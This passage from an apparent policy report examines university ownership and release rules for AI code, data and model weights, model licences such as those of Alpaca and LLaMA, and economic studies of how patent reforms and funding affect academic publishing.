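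*Blanket Intellectual Property Waiver Clarifications & KR Certification Update* (Montgomery and Ball, 2025) sets out the limits of College Park's blanket waiver. The waiver covers work funded by American foundations and other non-profits with written open-access or open-source policies, work under federal grants whose terms require open licences, and code from NASA grants. Projects with corporate or foreign sponsors need an individual waiver even if the sponsor wants the code open, and so do researchers who decide on their own to release code. Releasing code can therefore take less paperwork when a funder wants it released than when a faculty member does.

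The University of Maryland, Baltimore, adopted a similar waiver in January 2024 but still requires researchers to disclose the software to the technology transfer office (Frankenfield, 2024, *Blanket Intellectual Property Policy Waiver for Public Access/Open Source*).

Suppose the ordering project has a federal grant that doesn't require open code, and nobody wants a patent. At ETH, the student could post the program once the professor approved and they had worked through the list. At Minnesota, the policy would let the student and professor post it if they both agreed, though the guide says to go to the office first. At College Park, they would need a waiver, which could easily take too long to meet a conference deadline. But GitHub, where most researchers post code, doesn't require proof of the university's permission. Many researchers probably upload first and never learn there was a procedure,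 so the strictest rules may delay fewer releases than they appear to.

### Who owns data and model weights

Data raise a different problem because a training set usually consists of other people's work. The group's reordered data set contains texts that the university doesn't own, and some sources come with conditions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) gives the example of Creative Commons ShareAlike, which requires new works built from the data to carry the same licence. It is unsettled how far this applies to a model trained on the data. The group could avoid most of these problems by publishing only the order, as a list of positions in a public data set.

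It may not be possible to own model weights, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no settled precedent on the question. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that American copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because copyright requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights' values. Even if a court accepted the developers as authors, it could treat weights as functional, like a machine part, which copyright also excludes. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told TechTarget in *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data".

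A copyright licence permits what would otherwise be infringement. If the weights have no copyright, the owner has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked to accept the terms before downloading may be bound, but someone who got a copy from a friend probably isn't. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Henderson and Lemley add that copyright law may override some contracts that try to restrict copying.

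This uncertainty affects some licences much more than others. It makes almost no difference to a permissive licence, because the publisher wasn't trying to restrict use. A non-commercial licence on weights may not be enforceable against a company that never agreed to it, and then the commercial licence in a dual-licensing arrangement is hard to sell. A professor who hopes to build a company on a model therefore has a good reason not to release the weights, even though she might safely release the training code under the GPL or a non-commercial licence.

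In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence meant to cover a whole model package. It grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so recipients don't have to know which applies to the weights. Nvidia has adopted it. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to prefer it to Apache 2.0. He also noted that recipients lose their rights if they join a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes copyright, which may put off open-source developers who think AI companies misused their code. As with Apache 2.0, a university would have to check the patent grant before using the licence.

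### Stanford's Alpaca

The terms that companies attach to their models can limit what a university releases more than the university's own rules do. In early 2023, academics had few strong chatbot-style models they could study in detail. That March, a Stanford group announced one called Alpaca, which cost less than $600 to make.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* from LLaMA 7B, a language model that Meta had released under a non-commercial licence. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The group took 175 instructions with answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style, for under $500. Training LLaMA on these took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100. The five student authors then compared answers without knowing which model had written them, preferring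 Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and OpenAI's in 89. The test was small and the judges had built one of the models, but the result suggested that a university could come close to a commercial system on everyday requests.

The group released the data and the training recipe immediately and put up a public demo. It prohibited commercial use because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures. It asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. It later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the weakness of its content filters.

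On 13 April the group uploaded a file containing only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, according to the history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). Anyone who had LLaMA could recover the full model by following the instructions in Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, but the file was useless to anyone else. The group put both the file and the data under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, according to the Stanford project's README.

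These limits made little difference to researchers. The recipe was so cheap that anybody with LLaMA could rebuild Alpaca from the data, and Taori and colleagues argued that its simplicity meant releasing the weights would add minimal risk. The limits affected companies more, since even Taori and colleagues would have needed Meta's agreement to build a product on Alpaca. Without it, they would have had to start again from another model and other data.

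Probably neither company could have enforced its terms in court. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of LLaMA, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. Still, a university laboratory that depends on companies for its models has reasons to respect their terms, even if a court would not enforce them.

Model licences have loosened since then. In July 2023, Meta allowed most commercial use of Llama 2 but forbade using its output to improve other language models. It lifted that ban a year later with Llama 3.1, but required models built with it to carry the Llama name. The Chinese company DeepSeek moved from its own licence, which restricted use, to the MIT licence for its more recent models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January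 2026 had permissive licences. A group that repeated the experiment today could start from one of these models, generate the instructions with another and release everything for commercial use. It would still have to check the terms of both models, as Cooley warns that some open-weight licences limit commercial use or forbid training competing models on the output.

Some universities avoid the problem by training a model from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the second generation of a model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Alpaca. The group released the weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training code, the data and intermediate checkpoints. This was possible because the group started from its own earlier model and trained only on openly available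 data, leaving out material with restrictive licences. Few universities can do the same, since training the first generation alone took 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) and a national supercomputer.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Alpaca's release terms banned commercial use, partly because the model wasn't safe enough for the public. Such a ban is a crude remedy, since it stops harmless businesses but does little about malicious hobbyists. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) forbid particular uses and allow most others, including commercial ones in many versions. The licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using it to give medical advice, for example.

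*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers proposed licences with these clauses in 2018, and that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. In Chae and colleagues' sample of the most popular models, only 21.2 percent came with an acceptable use policy, either in the licence or alongside it.

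Such licences appeal to academics because they can publish a model and still set limits on its use. Otherwise, researchers who worry about misuse have to choose between releasing it for every purpose and withholding it. A licence lets them state publicly which uses they consider unacceptable, and companies that care about legal compliance will mostly respect it. Researchers who run the model on their own servers can also cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Some biologists have tried to use patents in a similar way.

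Licence terms are much harder to enforce once the weights are released. The researchers can't see what people do with their copies, and the doubts about copyright apply here too. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over such terms by late 2024, even after clear misuse. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses than leave it to private licences. Contractor and colleagues (2020) made an early case for these licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, but recognised that enforcement would create work for developers with few resources to do it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) called for tools to track whether users comply. A university could in principle enforce the terms itself, but it would gain little from suing over a model that earns it nothing.

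An ordinary open-source licence can also undermine a use policy released with it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 often overrides any separate policy because it grants broad rights with no conditions on use. Apertus, which has both, makes users agree to the policy before downloading the weights. This gives its developers better evidence of consent than a link would, but Apache 2.0 lets those users pass the weights on to people who never agreed to the policy.

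Many open-source developers object on principle to licences that restrict how software is used. The Open Source Initiative's definition bars licences that discriminate between fields of use, so a licence that forbids medical advice or weapons work doesn't qualify as open source, however reasonable the ban. Such restrictions also create a practical problem, because developers can't add them to code they received under the GPL.

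Use restrictions can also hinder legitimate research, including safety research. Testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice requires prompting it for medical advice, which some licences forbid if read literally. When researchers were testing whether Midjourney's closed image-generation model reproduced protected images, the company threatened in its terms to pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. It removed the wording after the researchers complained. Licences could exempt testing and evaluation, but each extra clause makes them harder to read, and companies' lawyers already have to review every unfamiliar licence. McDuff and colleagues therefore recommend standard clauses, with room for variation in fields such as medicine.

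University release procedures also make it harder for researchers to restrict how their software is used. Minnesota's policy lets researchers release software by themselves only under a common open-source licence, and ETH's checklist requires one that the Open Source Initiative recognises. RAIL licences, which forbid harmful uses, meet neither requirement. A researcher who wants to forbid such uses would therefore probably have to go to the technology transfer office, but could release the same program without asking the office if they set no conditions.

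## What economic theory predicts about publishing, patenting and secrecy

Within the rules, whether the professor publishes the ordering method, patents it or keeps it secret depends on what she gains from each. Economists have modelled parts of this choice, mostly with biology or industrial laboratories in mind. None of this work deals with AI model weights, but its assumptions are explicit enough that we can check whether they hold for AI research.

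### Priority as payment for disclosure

Academics routinely give away results that somebody might have paid for. In *Toward a new economics of science*, Dasgupta and David (1994) offer an influential economic explanation based on three assumptions: outsiders can't easily tell how hard a scientist is working, a result costs a lot to produce the first time but almost nothing to reuse, and whoever finds a result can keep it secret.

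In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) explain why science follows a rule of priority, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever is first. Nobody can observe effort, so a university that paid for it would also pay people who only claimed to have worked hard. It can pay for results, but only if scientists disclose them so that others can check them. It can't easily pay for second place, because anyone could copy the winner's result and claim to have found it independently. Under the rule of priority, a scientist can get this credit only by publishing, so she gives up control over who uses the result in exchange for recognition that it is hers.

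Most researchers who race to be first with a discovery lose, so racing would be a poor way to earn a living. Universities therefore also pay a fixed salary, usually for teaching. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, describes this as a two-part reward in which the salary protects researchers from bad luck and the credit for being first gives them a reason to work hard and publish quickly.

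In Dasgupta and David's account, university and company scientists may do the same work by the same methods but follow different rules about disclosing their findings. They call the two sets of rules Science and Technology. A government weapons laboratory belongs to Technology, even though taxpayers fund it, because it keeps its findings secret.

The theory predicts that academics will publish finished results quickly and in full, but hide half-finished ones that could help a rival win the larger prize. That seems to fit machine learning, where groups post papers within days of finishing them. The theory gives less reason to expect open code, data or weights, because the paper establishes who was first, while a clean, documented data set mostly helps other people. David lists poor documentation and reluctance to share raw data among the system's faults. A group could therefore follow the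 norms of its field, publish everything that earns credit, and still leave outsiders unable to repeat the work.

The two sets of rules can conflict within a single project. Researchers at Bell Laboratories discovered the transistor in late December 1947. They wanted to publish in *Physical Review* to secure priority, while the company wanted to understand the device better for its patent applications. Bell filed the first application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the paper came out. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 25 organisations could have made a transistor just from knowing that one was possible. AI companies face a similar problem, since rivals can learn from a published test score that a method works even if no paper describes it.

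Dasgupta and David concluded that this system is more fragile than people tend to think, and that cuts in public funding or careless experiments in pursuit of economic growth could damage it. But they don't say how large a commercial reward would outweigh credit for being first, which is what matters to a professor whose method may be worth millions.

### When research should move to a company

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argue in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* that universities should do some research even if companies could own every idea outright, because academics accept lower pay in return for choosing their own work. Their argument doesn't depend on the usual case for publicly funded research, which is that companies do too little research because they can't capture the full value of their ideas.

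In their model, a line of research has several stages, and only success at the last one produces something to sell, worth V. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or another approach that she may enjoy more but that does nothing for the product. She prefers the practical approach with probability α. An academic does as she likes. A company makes her take the practical approach every time, and taking it against her wishes costs her z, so the company has to pay (1 − α)z more than a university would. At the last stage, its control over her work adds (1 − α)pV to the expected return. The company is therefore the better place for the work when

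pV > z

The same test applies at earlier stages, with V replaced by the value of reaching the next stage. That value is lower the further the work is from a product, so research should start in a university, move to a company once, and stay there.

Aghion and colleagues also consider a technology transfer office that sells an idea as soon as any company will pay something for it. In their example, the product is worth 100 and takes eight stages, each scientist has a 10 percent chance of success when taking the practical approach, α is one half and z is 1. The best plan keeps the first three stages in the university, but this office sells after the first. At the second stage, the company can justify hiring only about two scientists, who have a 20 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent in the university. Selling early lowers the chance of finishing the product from 7.8 to 4.4 percent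 and the expected return from 2.08 to 0.06. Much of this gap comes from assuming that academics cost nothing, so that the university can put any number of them on the problem. Aghion and colleagues call this office an extreme case.

Selling early can also cut off new research. An approach that does nothing for the current product may start a new line of research, which academics will sometimes follow but a company will drop if it is too far from earning money. This probably applies to some safety research, such as a test for a failure that no current product shows. It would not apply to learning from human feedback, because that soon helped to sell chatbots.

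The model is less useful for predicting publication, because Aghion and colleagues assume that universities publish whatever they don't sell, and that whoever sells an idea promises not to share it. In practice, an idea can be both published and sold, as PageRank was. The model is more useful for predicting the professor's later work, since once she moves to a company, someone else can decide what she studies next.

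Aghion and colleagues' model also fits expensive AI research badly. For a university to sustain an early line of research that no company would fund, αz must exceed the cost of employing an academic, which they count as wages alone. If every researcher also needs a large computing budget, αz must cover that too, and the saving from lower academic pay may not be enough. The ordering method might still meet this condition because a group could test it on a small AI model, but training a large one from scratch probably would not.

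### Bargaining over what to disclose

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why some companies let their scientists publish by modeling the decision as a bargain. Before a project starts, a scientist and the company hiring her agree on her wage, whether to patent the result, and how much of it to publish. She values the recognition she gets from publishing, but publishing makes it more likely that somebody will imitate the company's product, which would cut what the company earns from it by more than half.

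The two sides choose whatever gives them the largest combined gain, and the wage divides it between them. The scientist accepts lower pay for more freedom to publish. If they publish at all, they keep adding to the paper until the recognition from a little more disclosure equals its cost to the company:

b = (Π − π) × the added chance of imitation

A company's research may lead to a patent, a paper, both or neither. A company loses less by publishing if it has a patent, because the patent can block imitators and has already revealed some of the paper's content. Gans and colleagues therefore predict that stronger patent protection will usually lead companies to publish more. They also predict that companies whose scientists care more about publishing will patent more.

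Their example is Human Genome Sciences, which published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004, after the United States made gene patents harder to get. The timing fits, but this is one company, and it kept filing more than 100 patents a year. It may have published less for other reasons, such as turning from basic discovery to products.

The prediction becomes less certain when Gans and colleagues extend the model to later generations of researchers. The owner of a patent can charge them to build on it, but they will pay less if they can learn most of what they need from the paper. A company that hopes for licence income then has a reason to patent but publish less. If scientists own the patents themselves, they publish in even fewer cases, because later researchers can bargain for a lower fee by threatening not to cite them. This result may not apply to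 professor's privilege, because the scientists in the model work for companies, and the countries that changed their ownership rules provide more direct evidence. In the journal version, Gans, Murray and Stern (2017) say only that patents and papers "can be" complementary.

For AI companies the prediction is weaker, because the courts' doubts about machine-learning patents leave them less protection against imitators.

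### An illustrative model with a university stake

The following model uses invented numbers to show what happens when a university owns part of a founder's company, which neither bargaining nor stages of research explains.

Suppose the professor can start a company that is worth $10 million if the ordering method stays secret and $8 million if she publishes it, because rivals will copy it. Publishing is also worth R to her, in reputation, future jobs and satisfaction. The university takes a share s in return for a licence, and she owns the rest. Secrecy gives her 10(1 − s) million, and publishing gives her 8(1 − s) million plus R. She publishes if

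R > 2(1 − s) million

If publishing would cost the company $2 million, the founder will publish only if she values it at more than her share of that loss. Her share is $1.66 million if the university holds a 17 percent stake and $1.90 million if it holds 5 percent. A lower university stake therefore makes secrecy slightly more attractive, but only a founder who values publishing at between $1.66 million and $1.90 million would change her mind. Most founders would do the same thing at either stake.

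Even this small effect exists only because the professor decides alone and ignores the university's part of the loss. If the professor and the university bargained over everything, as in the model by Gans and colleagues, they would publish whenever the paper was worth more than $2 million to them together, and the stake would affect only how they split the money. Investors could matter more. If the professor owned only 30 percent of the company but still made the decision, she would publish whenever the paper was worth more than $0.6 million to her. If investors made the decision, they would choose secrecy, since they get none of the benefit of publishing.

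The stake has a larger effect on whether she takes a licence at all. Suppose founding a company outside the university, with no licence and no university stake, would be worth $7.8 million to her in total.

| Value to the founder, in $ million | 5% stake | 17% stake | 25% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed company, method secret | 9.50 | 8.30 | 7.50 |
| Licensed company, method published | 7.60 + R | 6.64 + R | 6.00 + R |
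| Company outside the university | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 |

A founder who places little value on publishing takes the licence if the university asks for 17 percent and leaves if it asks for 25 percent, with the switch at 22 percent. The university would lose a holding worth $1.7 million by asking for 25 percent. A founder who values publishing at $2 million would still take the licence at 25 percent, and would publish.

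How her departure affects openness depends on how she escapes the licence. If she publishes the method first, without a patent, anyone can use it, and a high stake would have made the research more open. But she might instead leave with an idea she never wrote down or reported, and the method would then stay as secret as it would have been in the licensed company.

### If publishing helps the company

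The least certain number in the model is the $2 million that the company loses if the method is published. A company that sells services around a software tool may gain from giving the tool away, because more people will use it. If open release made the company worth $12 million, the professor would release the method whatever the university's stake, even if R were zero, and a lower university stake would increase her gain from doing so.

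However, an open release would leave the university with less to offer the founder, because she could use the permissively licensed code like anyone else. If a company without the university's licence would then be worth $11 million to her, she would take the licence only if the university's stake were below about 8 percent. At universities where the technology transfer office has a say over code releases, an office that foresees this has a reason to refuse. Ownership rules could then reduce openness through the approval of code releases, even though the stake itself gives the founder no reason for secrecy.

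### If the university files a patent first

A patent could reduce the company's loss from publication, but the professor has to wait for the filing before she publishes, and another group might publish first. Suppose the university's stake is 17 percent and the professor has a one in ten chance of losing the credit while she waits, which cuts the average value of publishing by a tenth. The company would be worth $9.5 million after publication with a strong patent and $8.2 million with a weak one.

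| Value to the founder, in $ million | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the method secret | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| Publish at once, no patent | 7.64 | 8.64 |
| File a strong patent, then publish | 8.79 | 9.69 |
| File a weak patent, then publish | 7.71 | 8.61 |

If R is $1 million, the strong patent leads the founder to publish a method she would otherwise have kept secret, as Gans and colleagues predict. The weak patent doesn't, and training methods are probably closer to that case. If R is $2 million and she can get only a weak patent, she does best to publish at once, because the risk of losing the credit costs her slightly more than the patent would add.

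## What happened when countries and funders changed the rules

Comparing universities can't easily show how academics respond to university ownership, because a university with unusual rules usually differs in other ways too. In 2011 Martin Kenney and Donald Patton compared six universities, of which only Waterloo, in Canada, let inventors own their inventions. According to *Knowledge Creates Markets* (Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, 2016), they found that Waterloo matched the University of Wisconsin-Madison in forming companies and beat the other American universities, despite having fewer faculty and less research support. But Waterloo is also strong in engineering and computing, where companies are cheap to start, so its ownership rule may explain only part of its record.

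Changes in the law give better evidence, because the same people work under the old and new rules and economists can compare them with people whose rules stayed the same. Between 2000 and 2007, Denmark, Germany, Austria, Norway and Finland ended professor's privilege and gave universities the rights to their researchers' inventions. Most studies of these reforms count patents and companies. Two American changes, one in research funding and one in the terms for using patented mice, are more directly relevant to what researchers publish and how others can use it.

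### Norway in 2003

Until 2003, Norwegian university researchers held full rights to their inventions. Since then the university has held the majority of the rights, as it typically does in the United States. In *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, Hvide and Jones (2018) used national records of workers, firms and patents to compare what university researchers did after the change with what other Norwegians did, including highly educated people who worked elsewhere. The comparison was needed because the reform came soon after the dot-com crash, when people in general were starting fewer technology companies.

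University researchers started companies and patented at about half the previous rate. Their new companies and patents also scored lower on Hvide and Jones's quality measures.

Some of this fall could be concealment. A professor who didn't want to give the university its share might not mention her company, but that would hardly affect the count, which comes from national records and not from the files of technology transfer offices. After the reform, academics also had more reason to put a company in a relative's name or to resign before founding one, and either would make the company harder to trace to the university. But if concealment explained the whole fall, there would have to be as many hidden companies as visible ones, which seems unlikely.

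The size of the fall in patents is less certain. *The impact of the abolishment of the professor's privilege*, by Catalina Martinez and Valerio Sterzi, mentions two descriptive studies of Norway that found a much smaller fall. Iversen and colleagues saw a dip in 2003 but thought it was temporary. Spilling and colleagues found that the share of patent filings with a public-sector inventor fell by only about 1 percent between 1999–2003 and 2004–2008. However, the public sector includes research institutes, where the privilege never applied, so a large fall among professors would look smaller in that figure. The share also depends on how many patents companies file. Hvide and Jones's study is probably the better guide to what professors did.

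The Norwegian reform was also a very large change. People who had owned everything became minority holders, whereas founders and technology transfer offices usually argue over a much smaller slice of a company. The number of companies fell by half when the university's share went from nothing to a majority, but we can't infer from that what would happen if the share went from 10 to 5 percent.

We also can't learn much from it about openness, because a count of companies and patents doesn't show whether a professor who gives up on a company publishes the idea instead or loses interest in it.

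### Germany in 2002

Since the German reform took effect in 2002, professors have had to report their inventions to their university, which has four months to decide whether to claim them. If it does, the professor gets at least 30 percent of the revenue. Professors may publish two months after reporting. In the ordering example, a professor who reported the method on 12 May could post the preprint on 12 July, but under the old law she could have posted it the same day. The new law also lets professors keep an invention secret if they neither publish nor patent it.

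*Individual Versus Institutional Ownership of University-Discovered Inventions* (Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, 2015) compares 3,718 professors with 8,294 researchers at public institutes, such as those of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies. The reform didn't affect the institute researchers, because the institutes had always owned their inventions. The comparison covers 1995 to 2008, and everyone in the sample had applied for at least one patent between 1978 and 2008. The table gives yearly averages per person. A researcher has industry ties if a company owns a patent that lists them as an inventor.

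| | Patents, 1995–2001 | Patents, 2002–2008 | Papers, 1995–2001 | Papers, 2002–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors with industry ties | 0.88 | 0.49 | 2.75 | 4.13 |
| Institute researchers with industry ties | 1.01 | 0.73 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| Professors without industry ties | 0.20 | 0.31 | 3.03 | 3.63 |
| Institute researchers without industry ties | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 1.32 |

Patenting by professors with industry ties fell by 44 percent, but patenting by the institute researchers, whose rules did not change, also fell by 27 percent over the same years. The effect of the reform is the difference, a fall of about 23 percent relative to the institutes. After adjusting for publications and career stage, Czarnitzki and colleagues put it at 26 percent. For professors without industry ties, the same method gives a rise of 39 percent. Most patenting professors had industry ties, so the overall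 effect was a fall of 18 percent.

Their explanation is that the reform made the university a third party to every deal. Before the reform, a professor who already worked with a company would hand over the patent in exchange for money or research support, and the company paid the legal costs. Afterwards, the university wanted a share and had to renegotiate the relationship. A professor with no such contacts used to have to find a buyer alone, so a technology transfer office could help her.

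The last two columns of the table are the closest these studies come to measuring openness, although Czarnitzki and colleagues used publications only to adjust for how much new knowledge each researcher produced. Among people with industry ties, professors' output of papers grew by 50 percent and institute researchers' by 65 percent, compared with 20 and 18 percent among those without. The reform therefore doesn't seem to have changed the number of papers nearly as much as the number of patents. This evidence is weak because these are raw averages for people who were also getting older, and a count of papers would not show a two-month delay or a missing data set.

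In *Knowledge Creates Markets*, the same group searched a database of German company formations for 1,946 professors and 4,551 institute researchers. They found 1,030 new companies between 1995 and 2008, whether or not the founders had used a technology transfer office. Professors and institute researchers both founded fewer companies after 2002, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Hvide and Jones had found a fall of half in Norway.

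Several things could explain the gap. The German government also budgeted 46.2 million euros for new regional agencies to help universities patent and license, which may have offset some of the harm from the change in ownership. The German sample contains only people who had patented, while the Norwegian one covers university researchers in general. Startups were also so rare that a change would be hard to detect. In more than 98 percent of cases, a German researcher founded no company in a given year. And before the reform, companies already owned most of the patents on German professors' inventions, so the professors had few patents of their own to build companies on. Czarnitzki and colleagues found no relationship between company-owned patents and the number of startups a researcher founded, but each patent a researcher owned herself was associated with about 34 percent more startups.

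The Norwegian estimate may also be too high. Institute researchers in Germany founded fewer companies even though their rights did not change, so company founding may have slumped across academic science in these years. A comparison with people outside academia could make such a slump look like an effect of the reform.

### Denmark, Finland and Sweden

Denmark ended professor's privilege in January 2000. *Effects on Academia-Industry Collaboration of Extending University Property Rights* (Valentin and Lund Jensen, 2005) examines the inventors of 976 patents that Danish and Swedish biotechnology companies filed between 1990 and 2004, using Sweden as the comparison because it kept professor's privilege. In Denmark, the share of inventors from the country's universities rose through the 1990s but fell steeply after the law, while the equivalent share in Sweden held steady. Danish companies turned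 to academics abroad, who eventually outnumbered the Danish ones.

Valentin and Lund Jensen think the most likely cause is that joint research in drug discovery starts too early for anyone to know what the results will be worth. A company could start work with a professor without first agreeing on who would own the results, but it has to settle that with a university before they begin. Much joint AI research is equally hard to value in advance. Denmark now publishes model agreements for collaborations between companies and universities, according to *Knowledge transfer*, a Danish government page.

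This study covers one industry, and other changes around the same time may explain part of its result. Venture capital for biotechnology collapsed in 2001. Denmark also had about twice as many new biotechnology companies as Sweden from 2000, so the Danish companies in the later years were younger and may have worked differently regardless of the law. Even if the law caused the entire change, the research moved abroad and did not necessarily become more secret.

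Finland also abolished the professor's privilege, in 2007. Ejermo and Toivanen found in *University invention and the abolishment of the professor's privilege in Finland* that patenting fell by at least 29 percent compared with a matched sample. Unlike academics in the other countries, Finnish academics knew about the reform in advance. When Ejermo and Toivanen counted the period after the announcement as part of the reform, the fall grew to 46 percent, which suggests that researchers had begun to patent less before the law applied to them.

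The quality of patents changed as well as their number. Martinez and Sterzi compared patents across Europe and found that university-owned patents became less important and less valuable in the countries that ended the privilege, while company-owned patents on academic inventions became more important. One possible explanation is that professors and companies kept their best ideas away from the technology transfer office. If so, universities had the least control over the most important results, and the same could easily happen with a promising AI method.

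As Martinez and Sterzi note in *Giving universities the rights to academics' inventions has backfired*, Sweden is now the only one of these countries with professor's privilege. A 2016 working paper by Thomas Åstebro and colleagues found that Swedish academics were twice as likely as American ones to start a company, but that the founders' average earnings fell in both countries. As with Waterloo, the comparison is limited because Sweden and the United States differ in much more than who owns inventions.

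### When federal money runs short

Company funding also changes what university researchers can publish, because sponsors' contracts often include review periods and confidentiality clauses. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when the mix of funding changes. It used Census Bureau records to link the grants of individual researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, publications and later careers. It then followed researchers who were already working in a narrow field when federal funding for that field was cut sharply but temporarily.

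The design relies on funding cuts to whole fields, which affect strong and weak researchers alike. Comparing researchers with and without federal money would mix the effect of funding with differences in ability, because weak researchers lose grants and also publish less.

After a cut in federal funding, researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but they patented more. The lost papers tended to be of higher quality. In *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the work, Babina and colleagues reported that private money replaced the lost federal money and had the opposite effects from it. Researchers with a larger share of federal funding patented less, were less likely to join an established company, and were more likely to stay in academia or start a high-tech company. Babina and colleagues concluded that private funders' incentive to keep results for themselves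 considerably affects researchers' careers and who owns their work.

When a field loses funding, its researchers have less money for a while, and a larger share of it comes from companies. Less money would by itself explain fewer papers, since researchers can't pay as many students, but it wouldn't explain more patents, which also cost money. The rise in patents therefore points to company funding, which would also explain why fewer researchers founded their own companies, if the sponsors already held the rights.

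Babina and colleagues provide the best evidence that funding affects openness, but it has limits. Researchers can both patent and publish a result, so the extra patents don't show that anything was hidden. The evidence of reduced openness is the drop in publications, and some of the missing papers would have gone unpublished whoever funded the work. The funding cuts in the study were also temporary, and each affected only one field. In 2025, the US government froze research funding (Harvard Gazette, 2025). A freeze across many fields could reduce publishing more than Babina and colleagues measured, because many more researchers would be competing for the same private money.

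### Access to patented mice

Ownership can also limit how others use a published result. In 1988 Harvard patented a mouse engineered to develop cancer, which it licensed exclusively to the chemical company DuPont. DuPont also controlled Cre-lox, a method for altering genes in chosen tissues of a mouse. The company asked academics to accept terms that limited how they could share the animals and gave it a claim on products from the research. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements with DuPont that made it much easier for academics to use and share these mice.

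In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used the agreements as an experiment, since they covered some engineered mice and not others. Each mouse in the sample was linked to a scientific paper, so the researchers could follow later work that used it. After the agreements, research on the affected mice increased significantly compared with research on the others, and most of the increase came from researchers exploring more varied directions.

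In the published version of the study, Murray and colleagues also report that new researchers entered the field and that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice. They describe the loss of variety as a neglected cost of strong intellectual property. Their results support a theory that two of them, Aghion and Dewatripont, had already developed with Stein, in which a company's control cuts off lines of research that don't lead to its product.

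The papers that introduced these mice were already public, so the agreements affected only whether readers could use the mice in their own research. The main doubt about the result is that many scientists already wanted to use the mice the agreements covered, so research on them might have grown faster anyway. Comparing them with other mice resolves this only if interest in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the agreements.

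### How far the findings apply to AI

The European reforms moved patent rights from professors to universities, but patents matter less in AI. Czarnitzki and colleagues say in a footnote that the change of ownership is "irrelevant" to startups that don't rely on patented technology. Many AI startups rely mainly on code, data and what the founders know. Even if the university owns the code, a founder can write a new program. For the ordering method this would take a good programmer perhaps a few weeks, whereas a biologist can't get around a patent on a molecule by remaking the molecule.

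AI founders can also start a company outside the university more easily. If a country introduced Norway's reform for AI alone, the number of companies would probably fall by much less than half, but the share that took a university licence might fall a lot. Anyone who uses the Norwegian figure to predict how an equity stake will affect AI spinouts assumes that founders have to stay and negotiate.

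None of the reform studies measured whether founders who avoided the university published their results first or kept them for the company. Someone could test this by comparing AI researchers' preprints and code releases before and after a university changed its terms.

The funding results probably apply to AI better than the ownership results, because a sponsor's influence comes from its contract and doesn't require a strong patent. That influence would be harder to measure in AI, though. Babina and colleagues could see companies taking control because patents are public, but an AI sponsor is more likely to rely on confidentiality, and papers that never appear leave no record to count. Companies also support AI research with computing time and access to their models, which a grant database could easily miss.

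Like the mice, model weights are something other laboratories need in addition to the paper. But mice have to be bred, shipped and fed, while anyone can copy a file of weights, as happened with LLaMA. Restrictive terms on weights that people can already download may therefore hold back research less than DuPont's terms did. They could hold it back more if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off, which DuPont couldn't do with mice in other laboratories. Safety researchers may gain the most from easier access, since they often want to use models in ways the developer never planned, and the mouse agreements increased that kind of exploratory research.

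It is less clear that people would keep producing AI models if they had to share them. Scientists kept making new mice after the agreements, but many of these mice come from academics, who get credit when others use them. A university group that trains a small model is in a similar position and would probably continue. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training has to earn the money back, so the continued supply of mice is weak evidence that it would do the same.

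## What publication records and surveys of scientists show

Studies of legal reforms can't show what individual researchers do with their papers after patenting or licensing something. To find out, economists have followed scientists' publication records over many years, and others have surveyed scientists about whether they delay papers or refuse to share data. Scientists who patent publish as much as their colleagues or more, yet those who commercialise their research are also more likely to report holding papers back. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the life sciences, where patents are worth much more than in AI.

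### Whether scientists who patent publish less

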